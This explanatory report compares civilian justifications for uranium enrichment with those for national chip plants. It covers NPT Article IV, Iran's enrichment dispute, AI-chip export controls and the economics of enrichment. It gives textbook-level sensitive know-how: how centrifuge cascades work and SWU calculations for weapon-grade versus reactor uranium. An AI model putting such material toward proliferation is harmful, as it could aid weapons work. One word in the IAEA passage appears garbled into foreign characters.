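# Civilian Justifications for Sensitive Technology: Uranium Enrichment Rights and National Chip Sovereignty

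## What makes a civilian plant sensitive?

A uranium enrichment plant that makes fuel for power stations can use the same machines to make the explosive material for a nuclear weapon. A factory that makes the most advanced chips for phones and laptops can also make AI accelerators, the chips companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Governments that own or want such plants defend them with a civilian justification, meaning a legal, economic or supply-security reason for having a plant that also has a restricted use. Other governments treat the plant, or the skill of running it, as a sensitive capacity, meaning that its ordinary civilian operation brings the owner close to a product they don't want the owner to have.

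Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, and governments broadly recognise a level of enrichment at which uranium counts as weapon material. They have not agreed on a performance level at which a chip becomes dangerous, and advanced chips have extensive civilian uses.

A civilian justification has three parts. Legal entitlement is the claim that the law permits the plant, or at least that other states have no right to forbid it. For enrichment, states cite Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on the peaceful use of nuclear energy. No comparable treaty covers chips, so a government that wants a chip factory relies on its ordinary authority over its own territory. Economic need is the claim that civilian customers will buy enough of the output to make the plant worth its cost. Security of supply is the claim that foreign suppliers might fail or refuse to deliver, so even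 a plant that loses money could be worth keeping as insurance.

The United States uses the supply argument for both technologies. Power Magazine reported in 2026 that the country's one large enrichment plant, in New Mexico, covers about a third of national demand. A ban on Russian uranium could cause a shortage once the government's power to grant waivers ends on 1 January 2028. For chips, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), a Georgetown University policy brief, warns that American designers such as AMD and Nvidia send their manufacturing abroad and would be unable to produce their most advanced chips if a crisis cut them off from foreign factories.

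A state can be strong on one part and weak on another. Japan has a recognised civilian enrichment plant at Rokkasho and reactors that could use its fuel, but the plant has produced no enriched uranium since 2019, according to *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) 2026 yearbook.

### Enrichment

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope (a form of an element with a particular atomic weight) that splits to release energy in most power reactors. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Most reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and weapon designers usually want more than 90 percent. The two isotopes are nearly identical chemically, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by mass, which differs by only 1.27 percent according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*.

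The standard tool for enriching uranium is the gas centrifuge. As Oelrich and Barzashka explain in *How a Centrifuge Works*, the plant feeds uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas at moderate heat, into a tube whose spin can reach 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. The spin presses the heavier molecules a little more towards the wall. Heating one end of the tube, or slowing the gas there with a scoop, then makes the gas flow one way along the wall and the other way along the axis. The heavier molecules spend more time in the wall current, so they drift to one end while the lighter ones collect at the other. Tubes along the centre draw off gas that is slightly richer in uranium-235 from one end and slightly poorer gas from the other.

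A single centrifuge does very little enrichment, so operators run many in parallel as a stage and pass the enriched gas from one stage to the next. This arrangement is called a cascade. Supplying one large reactor may take several thousand centrifuges.

A power reactor needs a large amount of slightly enriched uranium, while a bomb needs a small amount of highly enriched uranium. Oelrich and Barzashka stress that the same centrifuges can produce either, and that the operator only has to change how they are piped together. Much of the enrichment work comes early, because the quantity of material shrinks as the concentration rises. A tonne of natural uranium yields 120 to 130 kilograms of power-reactor fuel or, by the World Nuclear Association's figures, 5.6 kilograms of weapon-grade metal. A plant that already makes reactor fuel has therefore done most of the work towards weapon-grade uranium.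 The industry measures this work in separative work units (SWU), and Oelrich and Barzashka estimate that fuelling one large power reactor for a year takes about ten times as many SWU as enriching the uranium for one bomb.

Four suppliers hold more than 99 percent of the world's enrichment capacity. According to SIPRI's plant-by-plant figures for 2025, Russia has about 29 million SWU a year out of some 65 million, or 44 percent, Urenco has 17.5 million, China about 11 million and the French company Orano 7.5 million. S&P Global gives a slightly lower figure for Russia, more than 27 million, but still ranks it as the largest supplier. The British government and the Netherlands each own a third of Urenco, and two German utilities share the remaining third, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth* (2026).

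All but the Russians are building new capacity. Orano expects a further 2.5 million SWU of French capacity to start production in 2028, according to *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts. China is expanding faster. Zhang (2026) estimated from satellite images that two new plants would raise the country's capacity to about 14.4 million SWU by late 2026 or 2027, and then found a third new plant close to starting, which would raise the total to at least 15.5 million.

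### Reprocessing

The other route to a weapon is plutonium, which forms in any ordinary uranium-fuelled reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Spent fuel is about 95 percent uranium, 1 percent plutonium and 4 percent fission products, the intensely radioactive fragments of split atoms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Considerations for Reprocessing of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2025). Reprocessing separates these materials. In the usual method, PUREX, operators dissolve the fuel in nitric acid, extract the uranium and plutonium with organic solvents, and convert each to an oxide powder that can go into new fuel. Today's reactors can reuse the material only once. Supporters of reprocessing also hope it will reduce the long-lived part of nuclear waste, though the Congressional Research Service considers the size of that benefit uncertain.

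Reprocessing makes plutonium useful by separating it from fission products, whose radiation would otherwise make it a poor choice for a weapon. Plutonium from a civilian power reactor is typically 50 to 60 percent plutonium-239, compared with more than 90 percent in weapon-grade material, but SIPRI judges it usable even in a first-generation bomb design.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian材料, defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kilograms. That is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, owned 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2024. This is more than 5,000 significant quantities, although four-fifths of it is in France and Britain.

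France dominates commercial reprocessing, with two plants at La Hague that can process 2,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year. SIPRI lists 400 tonnes of capacity at Russia's Mayak plant and a 220-tonne line at Zheleznogorsk due to reach full capacity in 2026. Britain closed its last plant in 2022. Japan began building an 800-tonne plant in 1993 and now plans to start it in 2027. The owners of these plants have much less power over anyone's electricity supply than the enrichment companies do, because a country can run its reactors on fresh uranium and store the spent fuel, as the United States does.

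### The 20 percent line

Uranium is low-enriched if it contains less than 20 percent uranium-235 and highly enriched if it contains 20 percent or more. The IAEA treats only highly enriched uranium as material for direct use in weapons. It sets the significant quantity at 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 75 kilograms for low-enriched uranium.

The 20 percent line is a convention, and specialists dispute where it should fall. Some small reactors are designed to use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 5 and 20 percent uranium-235. SIPRI cites studies that found HALEU enriched above 10 percent could be used to make a practical weapon. The dispute was still active in late 2025, when *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”* (Moore, 2025) discussed a new article on the weapons potential of uranium enriched to just below 20 percent.

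Even so, inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, and there is little civilian demand for highly enriched uranium. The world held about 1,240 tonnes of it at the start of 2025. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) counts some 1,100 tonnes of that as in weapons or available for them, and the remainder includes large reserves for naval and research reactors. States without nuclear weapons hold about 4 tonnes in total. Few civilian power reactors use highly enriched uranium. One that does is China's first CFR-600, a fast reactor whose initial core came from Russia. Zhang, citing an industry source, reports that the newly built second CFR-600 uses the same kind of fuel.

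Plutonium has no equivalent of the enrichment percentage used to distinguish civilian uranium from weapon-usable uranium. IPFM counts about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium worldwide, of which about 430 are not available for weapons, and most of that material is in declared civilian stocks. A large civilian reprocessing programme therefore produces a large quantity of weapon-usable material.

### How a leading-edge fab makes chips

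A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Its machines lay down a film, coat it with a light-sensitive layer, project a pattern onto that layer, and etch away the parts of the film that the pattern leaves exposed. They repeat this for dozens of layers, until the wafer carries a grid of identical chips. The manufacturer then tests the chips and cuts them apart. The share of chips that work is called the yield.

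Lithography, the projecting step, largely determines how small the features can be. Older machines use ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print fine patterns in one exposure where older machines would need several. Smaller transistors let a chip do more calculation with the same area and power. The industry gives each process generation a name such as "5 nm" or "3 nm", but the name no longer corresponds to any one dimension on the chip. A leading-edge fab is one that runs the newest generations in commercial use.

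A chokepoint is a stage of production with so few suppliers that they can deny it to others. Lithography is the narrowest one in chipmaking because a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the EUV machines. In fabrication, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's advanced capacity. Zeng (2026), of the market research firm IDC, reported that TSMC had raised its target for the 3 nm generation to 165,000 wafers a month and that every existing line was full.

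### From phone processor to AI accelerator

TSMC is a foundry, so it manufactures chips that other companies design. Customers' engineers follow the design rules of a TSMC process, and the machines print onto the wafer whatever patterns are on the masks made from the design. Nvidia's recent accelerators come from TSMC's 5 nm family of processes, and AMD's MI350 and Google's newest chips come from its 3 nm family. Apple and Qualcomm have ordered phone processors from the same two families. An accelerator is usually much bigger than a phone processor, so a single flaw wastes more of the wafer and yield matters more, but it doesn't need a separate factory.

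Centrifuges can also make two products, depending on how they are arranged. But the two kinds of plant differ in a way that matters for policing them. A foundry changes masks all day for every customer, whereas an enrichment plant that sells reactor fuel has no commercial reason to re-pipe its cascades to reach 90 percent enrichment.

The features that distinguish an accelerator come mostly from outside the logic fab. AI models require the chip to move enormous amounts of data between its memory and calculating circuits, and ordinary memory is too slow and too far away. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking thin memory chips and joining them with vertical connections. Advanced packaging then puts the stacks next to the processor in a single unit. TSMC's version is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The market research firm TrendForce reports that TSMC plans to fit about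 ten processor dies and twenty memory stacks into one package by 2028.

Epoch AI estimated what share of the world supply of these three inputs went to the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, based on their 2025 output. The four companies used more than 90 percent of CoWoS capacity and of HBM by value, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic chips. The estimates rest on sales figures and assumed prices, since the companies do not publish unit counts, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by errors in those figures.

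The civilian justification for a chip plant depends a good deal on what the plant makes. Phones and computers give a government a legitimate reason to want a leading-edge logic fab, which on its own supplies only one of the three ingredients of a modern AI accelerator. They give it very little reason to want a large CoWoS packaging line or a high-bandwidth memory (HBM) factory, whose output goes almost entirely to AI. If the chip industry has an equivalent of the 20 percent enrichment line, it probably falls between logic fabs and these other plants, though no government has proposed it as a common standard and demand is already making the distinction less clear. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) found that by April the shortage had spread from packaging to 3 nm and 2 nm wafers, which phone makers also want.

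A few companies dominate both of these later stages. Chen and Li, in *Why TSMC's CoWoS bottleneck could lock AI memory makers into Nvidia's orbit*, name South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix and the American company Micron as the rivals for orders of the newest HBM, though TechInsights' *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout* (2026) notes that new entrants are emerging. TSMC leads in packaging. Zeng gives its target as 125,000 wafers a month, compared with Epoch AI's benchmarks of 65,000 to 75,000 for the end of 2025.

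### Why some governments restrict AI chips and others object

The case for restriction starts from the overlap between peaceful and harmful uses of AI. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out that no special mode separates the two, so a model that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Software is also easy to copy, while chips are physical, scarce and expensive, so a government that wants to slow a rival's AI has a better chance of stopping the chips than the models.

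Khan proposed a strategy for the United States before Washington adopted its broad controls. China bought most of its chips abroad, and the tools, materials and design software for advanced fabs came only from the United States and its allies. Khan advised them to withhold those inputs so that China would keep needing foreign chips, and then to block chip sales for uses such as military AI, surveillance and nuclear weapons design while allowing ordinary commercial sales. The plan works only while the chokepoints last. Judging by the 2026 figures for TSMC and the memory makers, the concentration it relied on remains.

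Critics doubt that denial can achieve much. Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can limit access to computing power, but they think preventing misuse is nearly impossible once a model exists, and they would put more effort into rules of conduct between states. They oversimplify the nuclear side when they describe reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose, since the plants at La Hague reprocess spent fuel from civilian reactors. Their main point still holds, because nuclear inspectors can weigh material and measure its enrichment, while an accelerator running a translation service looks the same as one running a weapons programme.

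A government targeted by export controls has a more direct objection. Khan's policy aims to keep China dependent by preventing it from building fabs that could supply its phones and cars as well as its AI. In the same brief, Khan urges Washington to pay for leading-edge fabs at home because foreign ones may prove unreliable in a crisis. Beijing can give the same reason for building its own fabs, and the export controls already in force give it stronger evidence that foreign supply is unreliable.

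## Does the Non-Proliferation Treaty give states a right to enrich uranium?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which states cite in defence of their enrichment plants, opened for signature in 1968 and now has 191 parties. It divides them into five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) and everyone else. Article I bars the five from helping other countries get nuclear weapons. Article II bars the others from making or acquiring them, and Article III requires those states to accept IAEA inspections and accounting, known as safeguards. Article IV covers peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

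The word "enrichment" does not appear in the treaty. Judging by its drafting history, a state without nuclear weapons may enrich uranium for peaceful purposes under safeguards, but other states do not have to supply the technology, and a state that runs a secret or military programme cannot rely on Article IV. Iran and the United States each reject part of this interpretation.

### The wording of Article IV

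Article IV was a concession to the states that were giving up nuclear weapons. It first appeared in the identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union presented on 24 August 1967. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980) credits it to requests from the non-nuclear states. Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who took part in the negotiations, records that those states feared inspection would become industrial espionage and the nuclear powers would keep control of fuel and equipment. Rich countries worried too. Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, told parliament in April 1967 that the country would accept nothing that hindered the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

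The first paragraph of Article IV says that nothing in the treaty "shall be interpreted as affecting the inalienable right" of all parties to develop "research, production and use of nuclear energy". Such a clause protects something the parties already have. Goodman (2026), a retired State Department official, therefore concludes in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* that the treaty recognises the right without granting or enlarging it. The article appeared in the journal of the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group. Romania's delegate took a similar view in 1968, calling the right inherent in a state's sovereign right to independent economic development.

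An "inalienable" right is normally one that its holder can neither lose nor give away, according to *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the ‘Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy’ Dilemma?* (2026), from the Indian defence research institute IDSA. The word does not specify which activities the right includes, and governments have still accepted limits on how they use the right. In the 2015 nuclear deal with the United States and other powers, for example, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent.

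The treaty recognizes a right to nuclear energy for "peaceful purposes" and "in conformity with Articles I and II". A peaceful purpose is not always enough, because Article II bans nuclear explosive devices even for civil uses. Brazil twice proposed an amendment that would have let every party develop nuclear explosives for such uses, and failed both times. But enriched uranium is neither a weapon nor an explosive device, so whether making it conforms with Article II depends on what it is for.

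Romania wanted to strengthen "without discrimination" by adding "on a basis of equality", but dropped the matter after Canada replied that the original phrase already meant that. The phrase supports a complaint about unequal treatment. Sokolski and Squassoni (2025), in *Actually, the NPT doesn’t guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*, argue against any right to enrich, but they also list countries whose fuel-making Washington has accepted, among them Japan, Argentina, Brazil and members of Euratom, the European atomic energy community. A state with a clean safeguards record could fairly ask why it should do without a plant when Japan has one at Rokkasho. Iran has a weaker complaint. The IAEA's governing board has found it in breach of its safeguards obligations, and other governments can cite that conduct as their reason for treating it differently.

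The second paragraph of Article IV covers trade and commits the parties to "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The non-nuclear states obtained this wording in stages. The 1967 draft covered only information. Nigeria objected that a right to take part in an exchange meant little if no other state had to take part, so the United States and the Soviet Union added the undertaking to facilitate. They also added materials and equipment after pressure from Italy, which worried about depending on American enriched uranium.

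Supplier states limited their obligation under Article IV to help other countries develop nuclear energy. Mexico had proposed that advanced countries have a "duty to contribute" to nuclear development elsewhere. Canada, Britain and the United States objected, and the final text commits advanced countries only to "co-operate in contributing". Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told senators that each party would have to cooperate only as far as it was in a position to do so. The commission added that Article IV did not override US atomic energy law or oblige the United States to meet every request.

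### A right to the whole fuel cycle

Iran makes the broadest claim. In a March 2026 working paper quoted by IDSA, it wrote that the right extends to all peaceful nuclear technology, including enrichment and reprocessing, and that states must uphold it "without any condition or discrimination". The non-aligned states, a large group of mostly developing countries, use milder language. In their paper, they assert each party's sovereign right to choose its own fuel-cycle policies, in line with its "rights and obligations under the Treaty". The legal scholar Daniel Joyner has also defended a strong reading of Article IV, under which other states have a legal duty to respect the right.

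The general wording of Article IV helps the case for a right to enrich. It covers the production of nuclear energy, which requires fuel, and makes no exception for making that fuel. When the UN General Assembly commended the treaty in June 1968, it stated in the preamble to its resolution that signatories would be able to acquire "equipment for the processing, use and production of nuclear material for peaceful purposes". An enrichment plant fits that description. Iran also cites the final documents of the treaty's review conferences in 1985, 2000 and 2010. The 2010 conference called for respect for each country's choices without jeopardising its fuel-cycle policies, and the General Assembly had used similar language in 1978. Such documents carry some legal weight because later agreement among the parties is a recognised guide to a treaty's meaning.

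The drafting history counts against the stronger form of the claim. Several countries proposed amendments to spell out rights to fuel-cycle technology and duties to supply fuel. The negotiators adopted none of them, and Goodman, relying on Shaker's account, concludes that they deliberately left the text unspecific. After the negotiations, at a conference of non-nuclear states in September 1968, Switzerland asked for access to secret nuclear technology, especially uranium enrichment, and Spain complained that the secrecy was contrary to the spirit of Article IV. The conference settled for inviting the nuclear powers to tell the IAEA periodically whether they might declassify anything. That compromise would be strange if the delegates had believed the treaty already entitled them to the technology.

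Lawyers distinguish a liberty, which means that no rule forbids an act, from a claim, which puts a duty on someone else. The review conference documents fit a liberty to enrich, in that other states should accept a party's choice to make its own fuel. They don't show that anyone has to sell it centrifuges. Iran also asserts a claim against interference when it argues that sanctions and attacks on its plants violate its rights under the NPT. Whether that claim holds depends mostly on law outside the treaty, such as the UN Charter's rules on the use of force.

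### A right that excludes fuel-making

Sokolski and Squassoni, two American non-proliferation specialists, disagree. They note that the treaty mentions no right to make fuel and that attempts to write one in failed. Their main argument is that an activity should not count as peaceful if safeguards cannot detect diversion early enough to prevent a bomb. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which drew on scientists from the wartime bomb project, concluded in 1946 that inspectors could watch an enrichment plant but could not give that much warning. Sokolski and Squassoni believe this is still true, and estimate that a country making its own fuel could build a bomb within weeks or months. Robert Zarate and Christopher Ford have also argued that the treaty's right to peaceful nuclear energy should not cover activities that inspectors cannot reliably safeguard.

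This reading has some support in the negotiations. According to Sokolski and Squassoni, diplomats from Britain, Sweden and a few developing countries wanted the treaty to rule out fuel-making and were told that the conference would deal with the point later, but it never did. Sweden's Alva Myrdal described the manufacture of a weapon as a long ladder with many rungs and asked which rung the treaty should block. She thought forbidding only the last step would be too late, and policing laboratory research would be difficult and undesirable.

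Proposals to guarantee fuel-making failed, but so did proposals to forbid it. A Soviet draft of 1965 would have barred non-nuclear states even from preparing to manufacture weapons, but the final Article II has no such ban. Switzerland told the treaty's co-authors in 1967 that it understood "manufacture" to exclude enrichment and plutonium extraction for civil purposes. Article III allows countries to export equipment for producing "special fissionable material", which includes enriched uranium, as long as safeguards apply. Regulating that trade would make little sense if the treaty had outlawed enrichment plants.

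The American ratification record is even harder to reconcile with Sokolski and Squassoni's position. William Foster, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Senate in 1968 that enriching uranium for a peaceful programme would not violate Article II if safeguards covered it, and that the same applied to stockpiling fissionable material and to plutonium-fuelled reactors. The United States government had told the other negotiators much the same about enrichment. These statements carry unusual weight because the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the text together and jointly decided how to answer proposed amendments.

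Sokolski and Squassoni acknowledge that senior officials under George W. Bush and Barack Obama conceded that Iran had a right to enrich, and regard the concession as a mistake. But it was close to what Foster had told the Senate four decades earlier. Sokolski and Squassoni's warning about detection time is a good reason for suppliers to withhold the technology or for the parties to agree on stricter rules, but it does not show that the parties agreed on those rules in 1968. Foster's condition was that safeguards apply to the plant, and he set no minimum warning time.

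### A permission with conditions

Goodman takes a position between these two. The treaty establishes no explicit right to any particular technology, but it generally permits enrichment and reprocessing that do not serve a weapons programme. Suppliers may refuse to sell the technology, and buyers may build their own plants. In one answer to allies' questions, which Shaker quotes, the United States said that the treaty "deals only with what is prohibited, not with what is permitted."

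Goodman spent thirty years on American non-proliferation policy, and this reading suits a supplier of nuclear technology. But Shaker's evidence supports the same reading, and he had no sympathy for supplier restrictions. He criticised the exporting countries for drafting their guidelines in secret and for being ready to deny technology to developing countries. He still judged that the treaty's promise of cooperation was weaker than a simple obligation to contribute.

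Under the permission reading, "inalienable right" sounds grander than it is. States that gave up nuclear weapons thought they were getting something in return, and a freedom they already had is little to get. That criticism of the bargain is fair, but the non-nuclear states tried to get more in 1967 and 1968, and the wording they accepted reflects how far they succeeded.

### How to judge whether the purpose is peaceful

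If the same plant can be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose, someone has to infer that purpose from evidence. In 1968 the United States declined to define "manufacture" completely but gave examples. It said that a state would breach Article II by building a prototype explosive device, even if it never produced a finished weapon, or by making components usable only in an explosive. Facts showing that a state was pursuing an activity in order to get a nuclear explosive would also count as evidence of a breach. Foster added that safeguards would help allay suspicion but would not settle the question by themselves.

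Goodman describes the result as a presumption under which other states should treat a safeguarded activity as peaceful until the state running it diverts material or carries out nuclear work in secret. In 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had been pursuing undeclared nuclear activities, and in 2005 the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance. The United States concluded that the undeclared programme was for weapons, which would breach Article II, and in 2011 the IAEA published information about possible military work. On Goodman's account, the secrecy was enough to end the presumption. The evidence of weapons work supports the more serious charge that Iran broke the treaty's central prohibition.

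The level of enrichment is another kind of evidence. The treaty sets no maximum, and a few civilian reactors use highly enriched uranium. But IDSA cites IAEA estimates from 2025 that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. This could contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity. Iran's only nuclear power station, at Bushehr, was designed for low-enriched fuel.

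IDSA explains Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium as a protest and a bargaining tactic, after the United States left the 2015 deal and Iran failed to get sanctions relief. That may well be right, and if so, it weakens the charge that Iran was making a weapon. It doesn't help Iran much under Article IV, because putting pressure on Washington is not a use of nuclear energy. The stockpile's existence does not prove a breach of Article II, but Iran has not shown a peaceful purpose that would bring it under Article IV.

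### Safeguards breaches and Security Council demands

Article IV mentions Articles I and II but omits Article III, so a government could argue that breaking safeguards does not affect its right. Goodman rejects this, reasoning that a state must exercise the right under the monitoring Article III requires. The parties largely settled the point in 1995, when they extended the treaty indefinitely and adopted principles that described the right as one to exercise in conformity with Article III as well.

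The treaty has no procedure for suspending a state's right. The IAEA's board can find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement and report it to the UN Security Council. If the board recommends it, the agency's General Conference, made up of all member states, can also suspend the state's membership privileges. Only the Security Council can order a state to stop enriching, and its authority comes from the UN Charter. UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, and their duties under the Charter override those under other treaties. As Goodman observes, the UN is older than the NPT, and nothing in the NPT reduced the Council's power to impose sanctions.

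The Council used this power against Iran in 2006. In July, it demanded in Resolution 1696 that Iran suspend all enrichment and reprocessing work, including research. In December, it repeated the demand in Resolution 1737 and imposed sanctions. Both resolutions recall the right of NPT parties to peaceful nuclear energy. The Council ordered Iran to stop while the IAEA's questions remained open, without ruling that Iran had no right to enrich. Iran called the demand unlawful and kept enriching.

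In 2015 the Council endorsed the nuclear deal, which let Iran enrich within limits, and agreed to lift the earlier resolutions. Britain, France and Germany triggered the deal's mechanism for restoring them in August 2025 and announced the next month that they were back in force. Iran, Russia and China say the move was invalid. This dispute matters more to Iran's present legal position than Article IV does. If the resolutions were validly restored, Iran is again under a binding order to suspend enrichment, even for peaceful purposes; otherwise, it has only its NPT and safeguards obligations to meet.

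Iran regards the UN Security Council and the IAEA as partisan. At the UN General Assembly in October 2026, its envoy accused both of "blatant hypocrisy", according to *No state can rewrite NPT to undermine Tehran’s right to nuclear energy* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. The envoy's claim that no state can rewrite the NPT has some force against a government that says the treaty forbids all enrichment, but less against the Council, which can restrict a lawful activity without changing the treaty.

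### The 2026 dispute over Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, within 48 hours of Oman's foreign minister reporting significant progress in American-Iranian talks. Three weeks later, Iran submitted its working paper on Article IV for the NPT Review Conference, due to open in New York on 27 April. The previous two conferences, in 2015 and 2022, had ended without an agreed document. IDSA thought it highly unlikely that this one would resolve the argument over Article IV. Goodman called debates about the scope of the right "both bitter and pointless" and expected that only a text quoting the treaty without elaboration could win consensus.

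The argument matters in the peace talks because Washington has been resisting any deal that would let Iran continue enrichment or keep its existing stockpile in the country. Russia's envoy to the IAEA, Mikhail Ulyanov, dismissed the American call for Iran to give up its nuclear programme, citing Iran's "inalienable right", according to Press TV's *Russia dismisses US call for Iran to abandon ‘inalienable right’* (2026). Article IV does not prevent the United States from asking for zero enrichment, and Iran could agree to it without breaking the treaty, just as it agreed to limits in 2015. But the NPT alone gives Washington no authority to impose zero enrichment, which would require a Security Council order or Iran's consent.

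António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed a compromise at a conference in Doha on 5 December. Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz to shipping, and the United States would accept civilian enrichment in Iran under inspection. Guterres also said that the NPT gives countries the right to enrich "up to 3.75%". The treaty contains no such figure, as The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens* (2026) noted. He may have been thinking of the 3.67 percent limit in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal.

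Iran's mission in Vienna replied the next day that neither the NPT nor any other binding instrument sets a 3 percent ceiling, according to Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026). The mission is correct about the NPT. The point also helps Iran in the negotiations, because accepting a limit that the law already imposed would not count as a concession. But the lack of a ceiling does not make every level of enrichment peaceful. Iran would still have to explain why it needed 60 percent uranium and face the dispute over whether the Security Council's order to suspend enrichment is in force.

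Iran may yet leave the treaty. Lawmakers introduced a withdrawal bill in March, and parliament took up an urgent version in September. Foreign minister Abbas Araghchi told the Doha conference that the NPT had failed to protect the country and that the attacks on its nuclear sites had prompted the domestic debate. Withdrawal would free Iran from Article II's ban on making nuclear weapons and end the safeguards agreement it signed under Article III. Iran could still describe enrichment as a sovereign freedom, since the treaty never granted that freedom. But without inspectors in its plants, it would lose the main evidence that could persuade other governments its purpose is peaceful.

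## Does domestic enrichment make sense as a fuel supply?

A country may have the right to enrich uranium but gain little from doing so. Thirty countries had working power reactors in 2010, and most of them bought at least some of their fuel services abroad, according to the International Peace Institute's *Nuclear Energy, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament*. For a country with one or a few reactors, buying enrichment abroad is usually much cheaper than enriching at home. The better argument for a domestic plant is that a foreign supplier might fail to deliver, as has happened before.

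### Separative work for a reactor and for a weapon

An enrichment plant divides its feed into a product, which is richer in uranium-235, and tails, which are poorer. Call the three masses F, P and W, and their uranium-235 fractions f, p and w. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) starts from the fact that both the total uranium and the uranium-235 must balance. It follows that W = F − P, and that the feed required is:

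F = P × (p − w) / (f − w)

The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026) gives the formula for the work:

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (1 − 2x) × ln((1 − x) / x)

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium gets closer to being purely one or the other. The formula therefore measures how much better separated the isotopes are in the product and tails than in the feed.

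A 1-gigawatt reactor needs about 20 tonnes of fuel enriched to 4.5 percent for a year's reload. Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent uranium-235. If the operator leaves 0.25 percent in the tails, the plant needs 184.4 tonnes of feed and produces 164.4 tonnes of tails. The value function V is about 2.780 for the product, 5.959 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each unrounded value by its mass in kilograms gives 55,602 + 979,554 − 897,734, or about 137,000 SWU. The World Nuclear Association's rule of thumb for a reactor of this size is 140,000 SWU.

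One IAEA significant quantity is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235, or 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Producing that much takes about 5,800 SWU, calculated with the same formula, feed and tails.

| | Reactor reload | One significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 20,000 kg at 4.5% | 27.8 kg at 90% |
| Uranium-235 in the product | 900 kg | 25 kg |
| Natural uranium feed | 184,400 kg | 5,400 kg |
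| SWU per kg of product | 6.9 | 208 |
| Total SWU | 137,400 | 5,800 |

The reload takes about 24 times as much enrichment work as the weapon. It contains 36 times as much uranium-235, but each kilogram of uranium-235 takes only about 153 SWU at 4.5 percent enrichment, compared with 231 SWU at 90 percent. A smaller reactor or a larger allowance of uranium per weapon would reduce the ratio, and Oelrich and Barzashka put it at about ten.

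A plant's size is a poor guide to how much other governments should worry about it, because a plant far too small to fuel one power reactor can still have enough capacity to enrich uranium for weapons.

### Why small plants are expensive

American reactor owners paid an average of $108.70 per SWU in 2025, up 11 percent from 2024, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. At that price, enriching the reload costs about $15 million. The average includes contracts signed years ago, so a new customer would probably pay more. In August, Centrus Energy (2026), an American supplier of enriched uranium, told investors that limited supply was raising prices.

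A small plant can't get close to that price. *Economic and Non-Proliferation Policy Considerations of Uranium Enrichment in Brazil and Argentina* (Short, Weimar and colleagues, 2008), written for the US Department of Energy, estimates the cost of building and running a Brazilian centrifuge plant at four sizes. Its figures are in 2006 dollars, so the last column below adds 60 percent, roughly the rise in American consumer prices since then.

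| Capacity (SWU a year) | Cost per SWU, 2006 dollars | Cost per SWU, 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 114,000 | $164 | $262 |
| 350,000 | $125 | $200 |
| 1,266,000 | $80 | $129 |
| 3,000,000 | $64 | $103 |

Most of the saving is in capital costs, which fall from $103 per SWU at the smallest plant to $42 at the largest. Labour costs fall from $37 to $6, while electricity stays at $10 at every size. In today's money, the largest plant's unit cost roughly matches the average American price. The smallest plant couldn't fully supply a 1-gigawatt reactor, and at its unit cost, enrichment for the reload would cost $36 million instead of $15 million. Any newcomer faces the same economics, including Saudi Arabia, which has no power reactors but is the subject of an enrichment feasibility study.

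These estimates are too optimistic for a country new to enrichment, because they assume it can scale up a working design without trouble. Brazil spent about 300 million reais on the first 4,000 SWU of capacity at its Resende plant, enough to meet 3 percent of one large reactor's needs.

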